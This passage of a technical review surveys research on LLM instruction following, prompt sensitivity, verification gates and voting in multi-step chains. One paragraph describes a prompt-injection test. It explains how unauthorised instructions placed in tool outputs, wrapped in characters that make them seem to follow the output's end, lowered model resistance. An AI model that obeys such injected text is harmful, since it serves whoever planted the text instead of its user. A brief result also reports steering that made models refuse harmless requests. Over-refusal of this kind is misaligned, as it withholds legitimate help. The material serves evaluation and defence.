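Experiments with conflicting instructions have found larger gains. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models two rules that can't both be satisfied, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences", and specified which should take priority. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and used a program to check which rule each reply followed.

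In the first two columns of the table, the higher-priority rule is in the system prompt and the other is in the user's message. In the last two, both rules are in the user's message, and the system prompt explains how to choose between them. Each cell gives the share of replies that followed only the higher-priority rule.

| Model | Rule in system prompt | With "You must always follow this constraint" | "Follow the first constraint provided" | "Follow Constraint 1 over Constraint 2", rules labelled |
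|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 36.6% | 71.4% |

Geng and colleagues found that emphasizing a rule with the words "You must always follow this constraint" raised obedience by about 10 points on average. The average gain fell to about 5 points when they made the tasks and rules longer and more detailed.

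Labels had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's obedience rose from 36.6% to 71.4% when the researchers put "Constraint 1:" and "Constraint 2:" before the rules and used those names in the system prompt. Geng and colleagues call this explicit marking, though it involved no capitals or bold type. The labels identified exactly which sentence the priority rule referred to. Without them, "the first constraint provided" was less clear, because a request to write a blog post about Japan came before both rules. The 36.6% was also a low starting point, since GPT-4o scored 47.0% with no priority sentence.

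The experiment doesn't test labels without a priority sentence, or a priority sentence that describes the rule instead of using its label, such as "follow the rule about minimum length". If the descriptive sentence worked as well as the labels, the gain would come entirely from the clearer reference. If labels alone also helped, part of the gain would come from separating the rules visually.

Whether emphasis works also depends on a model's existing tendencies. When Geng and colleagues gave conflicting instructions without saying which had priority, all six models produced lower case more often than capitals, and all tended to avoid keywords rather than include them. The models mentioned that their instructions conflicted in only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies. In a chain, the next step would usually have no sign that the previous one had chosen between instructions.

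Newer models do better, but they still respond to added explanation. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, running each case five times. In some cases, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave, such as an email telling the model to answer in another language. The table shows how often the models followed the higher-priority instruction as the system prompt got stricter.

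| Strictness | Rule against the user's request | Kept | Warning about tool outputs | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | States the rule | 78.3% | None | 63.4% |
| Middle | Adds limits on encoding and says to ignore attempts to override the rule | 93.2% | Says briefly that tool outputs are untrusted | 69.3% |
| Highest | Also prescribes how to refuse | 85.0% | Gives a detailed warning | 76.2% |

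The 93.2% and 85.0% figures measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't establish that overly strict wording backfires. At the highest level, a reply passed only if it both kept the rule and gave the prescribed refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, but the scores don't separate broken rules from refusals in the wrong words.

The rise from 78.3% to 93.2% is based on a fair comparison, and it comes from added content. The stricter version includes what to do when a user tries to cancel the rule, which the plain version leaves out. A developer could test whether the tone matters by stating the same facts calmly, for example "users may ask you to drop this rule, and it still applies". The effect of a warning also depends heavily on the model. Without a warning, Nova 2 Lite and the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 each resisted about 31% of the instructions in tool outputs.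 With the detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

McCauley and colleagues also tested a purely typographic change. They surrounded unauthorised instructions inside a tool's output with characters such as a closing quotation mark and bracket, so that the instructions seemed to come after the output had ended. The average share of cases in which models resisted the instructions fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. Typography can therefore change what a model does, at least when it misleads the model about where an instruction comes from. Kimi K2.5 did 12 points worse with the added characters, but Grok 4.20 did 10 points better, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in both versions.

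### Repeating the instruction

A reminder at the end of the input has produced some of the largest gains. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns, while the user gradually added rules about the form of the answers. Up to six rules applied at once, and a program checked whether the answers followed them. According to Kutomanov, the average share of rules followed by three models fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points. He also reports that a reminder at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100% in Mittal's experiment with added tasks.

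*MMMT-IF* concludes that the main difficulty is finding instructions scattered through the conversation, not carrying them out. The gain from the reminder fits that conclusion, but the reminder also repeats the rules and puts them next to the answer, as well as gathering them in one place. If gathering them is what helps, a developer could list the rules once at the start and never repeat them. SEQUOR gives some support for this, since models there did better when all three rules came at the start.

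Venkateswaran and Contractor's results suggest that repeating instructions helps even when the model has already received them at the start. Over their five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by about 20% when the instructions appeared only at the start and by about 5% when they were repeated at every turn. In a separate test on refusing harmful requests, the two models they examined did better with the instructions before the user's question than after it. Putting instructions last therefore isn't a safe general rule, even for models that benefit from reminders.

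Repeating a rule in a later step's prompt is different from repeating it within one prompt, because the later step may never have received it. In the currency example, step two's prompt could include the sentence "all amounts must be in US dollars" along with the table. This would help if the table said "EUR", since the prompt would then show that the figure needed converting. If the table gave only "500", the sentence might do harm, because step two could treat it as confirmation that the figure was already in dollars.

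### Raising attention inside the model

Venkateswaran and Contractor's SpotLight method tests the idea behind emphasis more directly. The user marks part of the prompt, and the software increases the model's attention to that part without changing the wording.

For each token $i$ that the model processes, it gives every token $j$ in its view a score $L_{ij}$. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

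$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{L_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{L_{ik}}}$$

The software adds up the weights of the marked tokens to get their current share of attention, $\psi$. If this is below a target, which was 10% in the main experiments, it adds $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$ to the score of every marked token. Because the model exponentiates the scores, this multiplies each marked token's contribution by $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$. The new share is

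$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi}$$

If the instructions had 2% of the attention, the software multiplies their contribution by five, which raises their share to 9.3%. The share falls slightly short of 10% because the total grows too. If the instructions already had 10% or more, nothing changes. The software makes this adjustment in every layer of the model, without changing the marked tokens' importance relative to each other.

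The method improved instruction following in all seven open models that Venkateswaran and Contractor tested. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 47% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45% to 54% for Llama-3.1-70B. The starting scores are low, though. Dong and colleagues measured 73% for Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark without steering. One difference is that Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, so that the software could mark them. If the rewriting caused the lower score, it lowered the score by more than the extra attention raised it. Running the original prompts through the same software, with the instructions marked in place, would test this.

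Marking can also show the model which text is relevant. In one test, models answered questions about ten paragraphs, only two of which were relevant. Their answers improved by about 10% when the software marked the supporting facts. The unsteered model wasn't shown where those facts were, so a fairer comparison would give it a sentence naming the two relevant paragraphs.

The refusal test offers some evidence for the worry about over-applied rules. The researchers prompted models to reply "I cannot answer" to requests on certain harmful topics and to answer everything else. As they raised the target share, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones that sounded harmful. PASTA, an older method that applies the same adjustment regardless of how much attention the instructions already get, made two models refuse every harmless request. In another example, an extreme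 target made the model's answer incoherent.

More attention to an instruction can therefore improve compliance up to a point, after which the model applies the rule where it doesn't belong. None of these experiments measured how much capital letters change a model's attention, so they don't establish that capitals have the same effect. SpotLight needs access to the model's internal calculations, so developers can't use it with a closed model through the provider's interface.

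### A test that would isolate emphasis

A direct test would keep the words of an instruction the same and change only the typography. The currency rule could be one of ten in a realistic prompt for step one, in the following versions:

| Version | Change | Compared with the plain version, it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The starting rate |
| Capitals | Same sentence in capitals | The effect of capitals |
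| Bold | Same sentence between bold markers | The effect of bold type |
| Everything in capitals | All ten rules in capitals | Whether emphasis needs contrast |
| Another rule in capitals | Currency rule unchanged | Whether emphasis on one rule harms the others |
| "IMPORTANT:" | One word added to the plain sentence | The effect of a claim about priority |
| Reason | "The next step assumes dollars" added | The effect of an explanation |

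The researcher would have to choose documents on which the model follows the rule about 80% of the time when it is written without capitals. If the model already converts every amount, capitals can't improve the result. Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take about 200 runs of each version, and detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900. The runs should cover many different company accounts, because 900 runs on one document would only show what happens with that document.

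A program could check the converted amounts and the other nine rules to see whether following one rule more often makes the model follow the others less often. Some of the documents should also contain figures that the model should not convert, such as amounts already in dollars and numbers of employees. If the capitals make the model multiply the number of employees by 1.10, they have caused a new error that passes to later steps.

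McMillan's set-up could provide a first answer on whether capitals make coding agents more likely to follow an instruction. It already has an instruction that agents never carry out by accident and a program that checks every function, so it would need only one more version of the file, with the same sentence in capitals.

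## Remedies outside the wording: training, context control, voting and checks

When rephrasing an instruction no longer helps, a developer can still change the model or the chain around it. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) argues for changing the model, because run-time fixes add overhead to every task or call and the sensitivity returns once they are removed, whereas training can make the model itself steadier. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) assume instead that models will keep making errors. They point out that digital communication constantly loses and flips bits but still works because error correction repairs the damage, and they want to build chains of model calls on the same principle.

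A steadier model isn't necessarily more accurate. If a model gets the same 90% of steps right under every phrasing, its prompt sensitivity is zero, but a chain of 20 steps in which every error is fatal still succeeds only 12% of the time. Steadiness gives the developer confidence that test results will still hold after someone edits the prompt.

### Steadier answers without retraining

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several methods on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. All 52 tasks involved choosing from a few possible answers. For each task they measured the spread in accuracy between the best and worst of ten prompt formats. The table shows how many models had a significantly smaller spread with each method than with an ordinary prompt containing two solved examples.

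| Method | How it works | Models with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average score over a batch of questions | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model further on examples in many formats | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy the most but increased the spread on one model. Using varied formats with a penalty for answers that differed between formats gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than using varied formats alone. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalises answers that change after random token swaps in the prompt, ranked last of the five main approaches for answer quality.

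Batch calibration needs almost no extra computation. Suppose a step labels invoices "paid" or "unpaid", and a new separator raises the model's score for "paid" by the same amount on every invoice. The average score for "paid" rises by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. But if 90% of the invoices really are paid, the average should be high, and subtracting it pushes borderline cases towards "unpaid". Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by removing examples from each task until one answer made up 90% of those left. Batch calibration's performance then fell more than any other method's, and it ranked below the ordinary prompt.

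Seleznyov and colleagues also found that models' scores varied more between formats when the models wrote their answers than when a program picked the most probable option. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points with written answers and 1.5 with the program's picks. Hua and colleagues appear to have found the reverse, but they had a language model judge the written answers, while Seleznyov and colleagues accepted only exact matches to the expected text. Some of the 16 points may therefore come from correct answers that were marked wrong because of their form.

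Most of these methods need the model's probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version of the ensemble on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, in which the model answers in several formats and the most common answer is chosen. On ten tasks, the average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with accuracy almost unchanged. Both models were already much steadier than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose spreads on the same tasks were 16 and 19 points. However, the larger models still varied by 8 to 10 points on a few tasks.

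Counting votes is also safer than averaging probabilities when one format works badly. If there are two possible answers and three formats give the right one probabilities of 60%, 60% and 5%, the average is 42%, so the wrong answer is chosen. A majority vote selects the right answer, two to one.

### Training on many phrasings

Fine-tuning on varied prompts helped more in Sadrieh and Štefánik's *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026). They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Each dataset had several prompt templates written by people. They used base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models that had. Varied prompts may help mainly when a model is first learning to follow instructions.

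The main score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a reply's wording matches a reference answer. Compared with training on one template per dataset, training on many raised the score with each model's worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models gained less, and several multi-template methods lowered Llama3.1-8B's worst-template score. Without this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 when its prompt included four solved examples, close to the 0.673 it averaged with the best multi-template training.

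The grouping of training examples also mattered. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and the gains were most reliable when every example in a batch used the same template. Two more elaborate methods, PPCL and CoIN, mostly did no better. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under different templates, while CoIN pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts with the same meaning. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that CoIN brought these representations together when the prompt came with its answer, as in training, but hardly at all when the model read the prompt alone, as it would in use.

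With every method, the best and worst templates still differed by 40% to 57% of performance. As in Hua and colleagues' tests, some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Rouge-L compares wording and the expected answer text sometimes differs between templates for the same dataset.

Sadrieh's thesis examines how different phrasings of a question conflict during training. Each phrasing produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs on 57% of the parameters. This is less conflict than chance would produce, since random signs would conflict on 87.5% of the parameters with four phrasings, and the datasets had between 4 and 15. Averaging the gradients still cancelled about a fifth of their size.

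Sadrieh developed two ways of combining the gradients. Suppose the gradients from three phrasings would change the same parameter by 3, 2 and −2. Ordinary training would average these changes to 1. The first method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest 20% of the changes for each phrasing, picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If none of these three changes is dropped, the result is 2.5. The second method, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% at random and scales up the rest, but otherwise works the same way.

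To measure the effect, Sadrieh looked at how much the score on a single question varies between templates, which a dataset's averages can hide. If one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second, both score 50%, although each question's result depends entirely on the template. The thesis defines the hidden share as

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template's average}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst template on a question}}$$

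The share is 100% in this example and averaged 54% in Sadrieh's tests. (Guessing would push it up too, since a model that answers at random under 15 templates scores close to 100% on this measure. The share was lower for the larger model in both families, so guessing may explain part of the 54%.)

The two methods nearly halved the variance on individual questions in the fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. For answers that are either right or wrong, halving this variance also halves the chance that switching templates changes whether the answer is correct, which would be useful in a chain. However, the fully fine-tuned models were the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter models used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

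Sadrieh's main measure also leaves out questions that a model gets wrong under every template, because consistent failure would otherwise look like stability. But if a model used to get a question right under one template in ten and now never does, the question drops out and the measure can improve. The small change in accuracy suggests that this didn't happen often. Counting how many questions went from sometimes right to always right, and how many to always wrong, would show how often it did.

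Training with these methods takes more memory because the program has to store a separate gradient for each phrasing, up to 15 times the usual amount. It can spread these gradients over several processors. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took four high-end graphics processors, and each run on many templates lasted six to ten hours. The whole project used about 3,000 processor hours. People who use a closed model through its provider's interface can't change how it learns from each phrasing, so they depend on the model's developer to apply this remedy.

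### A check at every hand-off

*The Hallucination Snowball* tests the other approach, building checks into the chain. It uses the researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer chain described earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and 346 planted errors. The researchers ran the chain without checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a gate at each of the three hand-offs. The checks are programs that compare the numbers in an agent's output with reference values, allowing a 2% difference. When a gate finds a wrong number, it adds a note correcting it for the next agent.

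| Result | No check | Final check | Gate at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survive in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency of the report, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that the timing of checks matters more than whether a developer checks at all. The gates differed from the final check both in timing and in being able to trigger a correction, and the results don't separate the two. The final check ran after the last agent and only recorded what it found, so the reports it checked came from what was in effect an unchecked chain. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must therefore be variation between runs.

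The same reasoning casts doubt on the loss of quality. The paper reports that the gates lowered the consistency score from 4.44 to 3.93. But the unchecked chain, which worked in the same way as the chain that scored 4.44, scored only 4.16. That difference of 0.28 is larger than the 0.23 between the unchecked chain and the gated one. A report can also score well on consistency when its figures are false.

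There is still good reason to check early. If the analyst calculates a growth rate from a wrong cost figure, a final check that replaces only the cost figure leaves the growth rate wrong. A fair test of when to check would let the final check correct the report, and would count derived errors as well as planted ones.

In 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. The paper calls this a failure to follow instructions. The correction was itself an instruction that a model could ignore. The paper suggests giving the next agent the correct value explicitly. A program that already knows the right number could also substitute it for the wrong one before the next agent reads the text.

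The gates added about 0.9 seconds in total and no model calls. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But the program had reference values to compare with, and most developers would have to take theirs from the source documents. A value that matches the source can still be wrong. In the currency example, the company's accounts list 500, so a gate would have to check the currency as well as the number to catch the unconverted figure.

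### Why the gates catch the same errors

*The Hallucination Snowball* also proposes a formula for how many errors get past a series of gates. It treats the chain as a Markov process, in which what happens to an error at each stage depends only on its current state. The first gate missed 24.6% of the planted errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. Multiplying these rates gives

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 = 0.106$$

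so 10.6% of the errors should escape all three gates. The paper compares this with the 16.2% that survived and attributes the gap mainly to differences in how the agents write numbers, such as rounding.

The comparison mixes two quantities, because the writer can leave out an error that every gate missed. If 10.6% of errors escape, the gates should together catch 89.4%. They caught 76.9%, and the first gate alone caught 75.4%. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. If the later gates had caught errors independently, they would have found about 48 of those 85, but they found 5.

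That makes sense, since all three gates run the same program, so a number it fails to recognise at the first hand-off will probably get past it at the second. A later gate would add more if it checked something else, for example by recalculating the growth rate from the figures beside it.

A simpler calculation comes closer to the measured result. The gates never caught 80 of the 346 errors. If those 80 survived at the same rate as errors in the unchecked chain (60.7%) and all the caught errors disappeared, about 49 would remain, or 14%. The actual number was 56, or 16.2%. This is only one data set, and the calculation was done after the result was known, but it doesn't assume that the gates work independently.

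The paper also presents the 89.3% miss rate at the last gate as a sign that errors become almost impossible to detect once they are part of a narrative. But the paper calculates its percentages from all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The table instead compares the errors each gate flagged with the wrong figures still in the text it checked.

| Gate after | Errors flagged, share of all 346 | Wrong figures still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
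|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column assumes that the gates flagged only figures still in the text. The third gate still does worse than the others on this measure, but it flags almost half of the remaining figures rather than a tenth.

The second row raises a question about the paper's main advice to put a gate at the first hand-off before adding any others. The first gate flagged 261 wrong figures and missed 85, but about 243 wrong figures were still in the analyst's text after the first correction. At least 158 of these had been flagged, though the analyst may have quoted some of them beside the right value. Most of the remaining wrong figures disappeared at the writer's stage, after the second gate had flagged many of them again. Flagging three quarters of the errors doesn't necessarily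 remove them, and a run with only the first gate would show how much it achieves alone.

### Voting

In voting, the program runs a step several times and passes the most common answer to the next step. Unlike a gate, voting doesn't need a reference to compare the output with.

If a step has a 90% chance of being right, three independent runs produce a correct majority with probability

$$3(0.9)^2(0.1) + (0.9)^3 = 0.972$$

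Over a chain of 20 steps in which every error is fatal, this raises the chance of success from 12% to 57%, but it takes three times as many model calls. The gain depends on the runs making different errors. If the model fails on the same 10% of steps every time, all three votes on those steps are wrong and voting doesn't help. The table shows the chance of success over the 20 steps for different amounts of shared error, with single-run accuracy fixed at 90%.

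| Errors | One run per step | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 57% | Almost 100% |
| Half shared by every run | 12% | 31% | 36% |
| All shared by every run | 12% | 12% | 12% |

When half the errors are shared, extra votes soon stop helping, because 5% of the steps go wrong however many times the program asks.

Voting makes the model's usual result more frequent, so it reduces occasional errors but increases errors that occur in most runs. In the currency example, a model that converts the amount in 80% of runs would do so in 89.6% of majority votes over three runs. On a document where it converts the amount in only 40% of runs, voting would lower the rate to 35%.

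Changing the prompt between votes may help with shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt so that the votes don't all depend on one wording that happens to confuse the model. The format vote by Seleznyov and colleagues takes a similar approach. Prompt sensitivity is useful here, because a question the model gets wrong in one phrasing may be easy in another. Training a model to give the same answer to every phrasing can therefore conflict with this kind of voting. Such training helps when the answer is right, but when the answer is wrong, it removes the disagreement that a vote could have used.

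### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used voting on a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. MAKER made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

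Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model had to return its move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call.

The program kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

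$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Meyerson and colleagues report an error rate of roughly one in a thousand for replies of normal length, and at that rate the lead makes a very large difference.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of completing every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
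| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

They used a lead of three, so most steps needed only three valid votes. In their formula, the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on larger pieces of work costs much more, because whole sequences have to match. If each step is 99% accurate, a block of 100 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and the formula puts the cost per step at about 2.7 times that of voting on each step. For blocks of 1,000 steps, the cost per step is about 23,000 times as high.

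These numbers assume independent errors, and Meyerson and colleagues worked to make the errors nearly independent. In their tests, the error rate rose to about 10% once a reply exceeded roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. The program therefore discarded any reply that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and requested another. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds reduced it.

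Some shared errors remained, and step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but gave different new positions, so their votes counted for different answers. If the positions had matched, the wrong answer might have won.

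Sinha and colleagues also tried voting in their work on long tasks, but it helped little. Qwen3-32B's horizon of 15 turns implies a step accuracy of 95.5%. If errors were independent, three votes on each turn would raise that accuracy to 99.4% and extend the horizon to about 117 turns. The small gain therefore suggests that the votes shared many of their errors. One likely reason is that every vote in the running-sum task is based on the same long history, including earlier mistakes, while each call in MAKER starts with a fresh context. MAKER also votes on steps that the model almost always gets right.

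The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, every step has exactly one right answer, and the current position and last move contain everything the next step needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve it without a language model, but their aim was to test long chains. Few business tasks divide so neatly. Two correct summaries of a report will rarely match word for word, so counting votes would require another model to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that model could also make errors. Early tests on multiplying large numbers came closer to ordinary work because the system also had to divide up the problem itself. Accuracy rose with more votes, though each multiplication still had only one right answer.

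### Structured outputs

Structured output is a setting that forces a reply into a fixed format, such as a list of named fields. The software allows only tokens that fit the format, so the model can't leave out a bracket or add a sentence of explanation. This should prevent most of the format errors that stop a chain. Such errors often stopped runs in AgentVerse, although some of those runs would have failed later for another reason.

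Forcing a format may hide reasoning errors. In MAKER, a badly formatted reply was often a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong too, so the program asked again. A forced format removes that signal, and the next step then receives a well-formatted wrong answer when it might have received an error message. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary tasks, since Meyerson and colleagues compared discarding badly formatted replies with repairing them and did not test forced formats.

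The choice of fields also matters. In the currency example, a developer might define one field for the amount and another for the currency, but allow only "USD" in the second. A model that failed to convert the amount would have to write "500" and "USD", which is worse than the original table with no label. If the field accepts any currency, the model can write "500" and "EUR", and a program can detect that the figure needs converting.

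Handing off the value, its unit and its source in separate fields might also prevent the loss of detail when each agent rewrites the previous agent's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* mentions this as an alternative to gates but doesn't test it. A good first test would use the same 346 planted errors to compare a chain that passes on text with one that passes on fields.

### Rules that code can enforce

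The surest way to prevent a model from failing to follow an instruction is to have a program do the task instead. In step one, the model could copy the amount and currency as they appear in the accounts, and ordinary code could multiply by the exchange rate. The model could still copy the wrong number, but it could no longer skip the conversion. A program could also add McMillan's "// @tracked" comment to every function, so the rule would not need to be in a prompt.

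When a step needs a model, code can often check the output, and a reliable check helps much more than extra votes. Suppose a model follows a rule in 80% of runs and a program can tell for certain whether it did. With up to three independent attempts, the chain gets an acceptable output 99.2% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$) and uses 1.24 calls on average. A majority vote among three runs uses three calls and reaches only 89.6%. Retries should start from a clean context, because *Why Retrying Fails* describes a higher error rate when the failed attempt is left in. If the model always fails on a particular document, the check can at least stop the chain.

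MAKER also used checks like this, but only simple ones. Its program rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, but it didn't check whether moves were legal. A legality check would have ruled out the wrong answers printed for step 10,241 without an 18-vote contest.

Code can only enforce rules that someone has defined precisely. A program can count words or compare currencies, but it can't easily decide whether a summary mentions the most important risk. An LLM judge can be given such rules, but it is a much weaker check. In Harada and colleagues' test, GPT-4o approved most of the faulty replies to prompts with ten rules. The program's own records can also be wrong. In the experiment on task state, an agent skipped a necessary step because the software had mistakenly marked it as done.

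### Restating rules and choosing what each step reads

A rule that code can't enforce should at least be in the model's context when it applies. MAKER restated the rules and the strategy in every call, and its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the restated rules and how much from the short context. In Serval's counter test, which gives a cleaner comparison, a reminder of the correct count prevented failures that a neutral sentence of the same length did not.

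The number of tokens that reminders add depends on whether the program keeps them in the history. A 100-token reminder at each of 40 steps adds 4,000 tokens if the program removes it after use. If every reminder stays, the model processes the first one 40 times, the second 39 times and so on, which adds 82,000 tokens in total. More reminders also mean more instructions in each prompt, and Harada and colleagues found that each added rule makes the model less likely to follow the others. It is probably best to restate only the rules that apply to the current step.

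A short context worked in the puzzle because the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs to know about the past. The later agents in the Snowball chain also had short contexts, but they could not check a figure without the filings. Whether shortening a history helps therefore depends on what is removed, as the conflicting results on self-conditioning suggested. Similarly, a reasoning mode can help only if the model still has enough information to work out the answer again. For the revenue report, step two would need this year's amount, its currency, the exchange rate and last year's figure in dollars. It would not need the other pages of the accounts or anything the first agent wrote while looking for the number, although a reviewer would still need a reference to the page where the number appeared.
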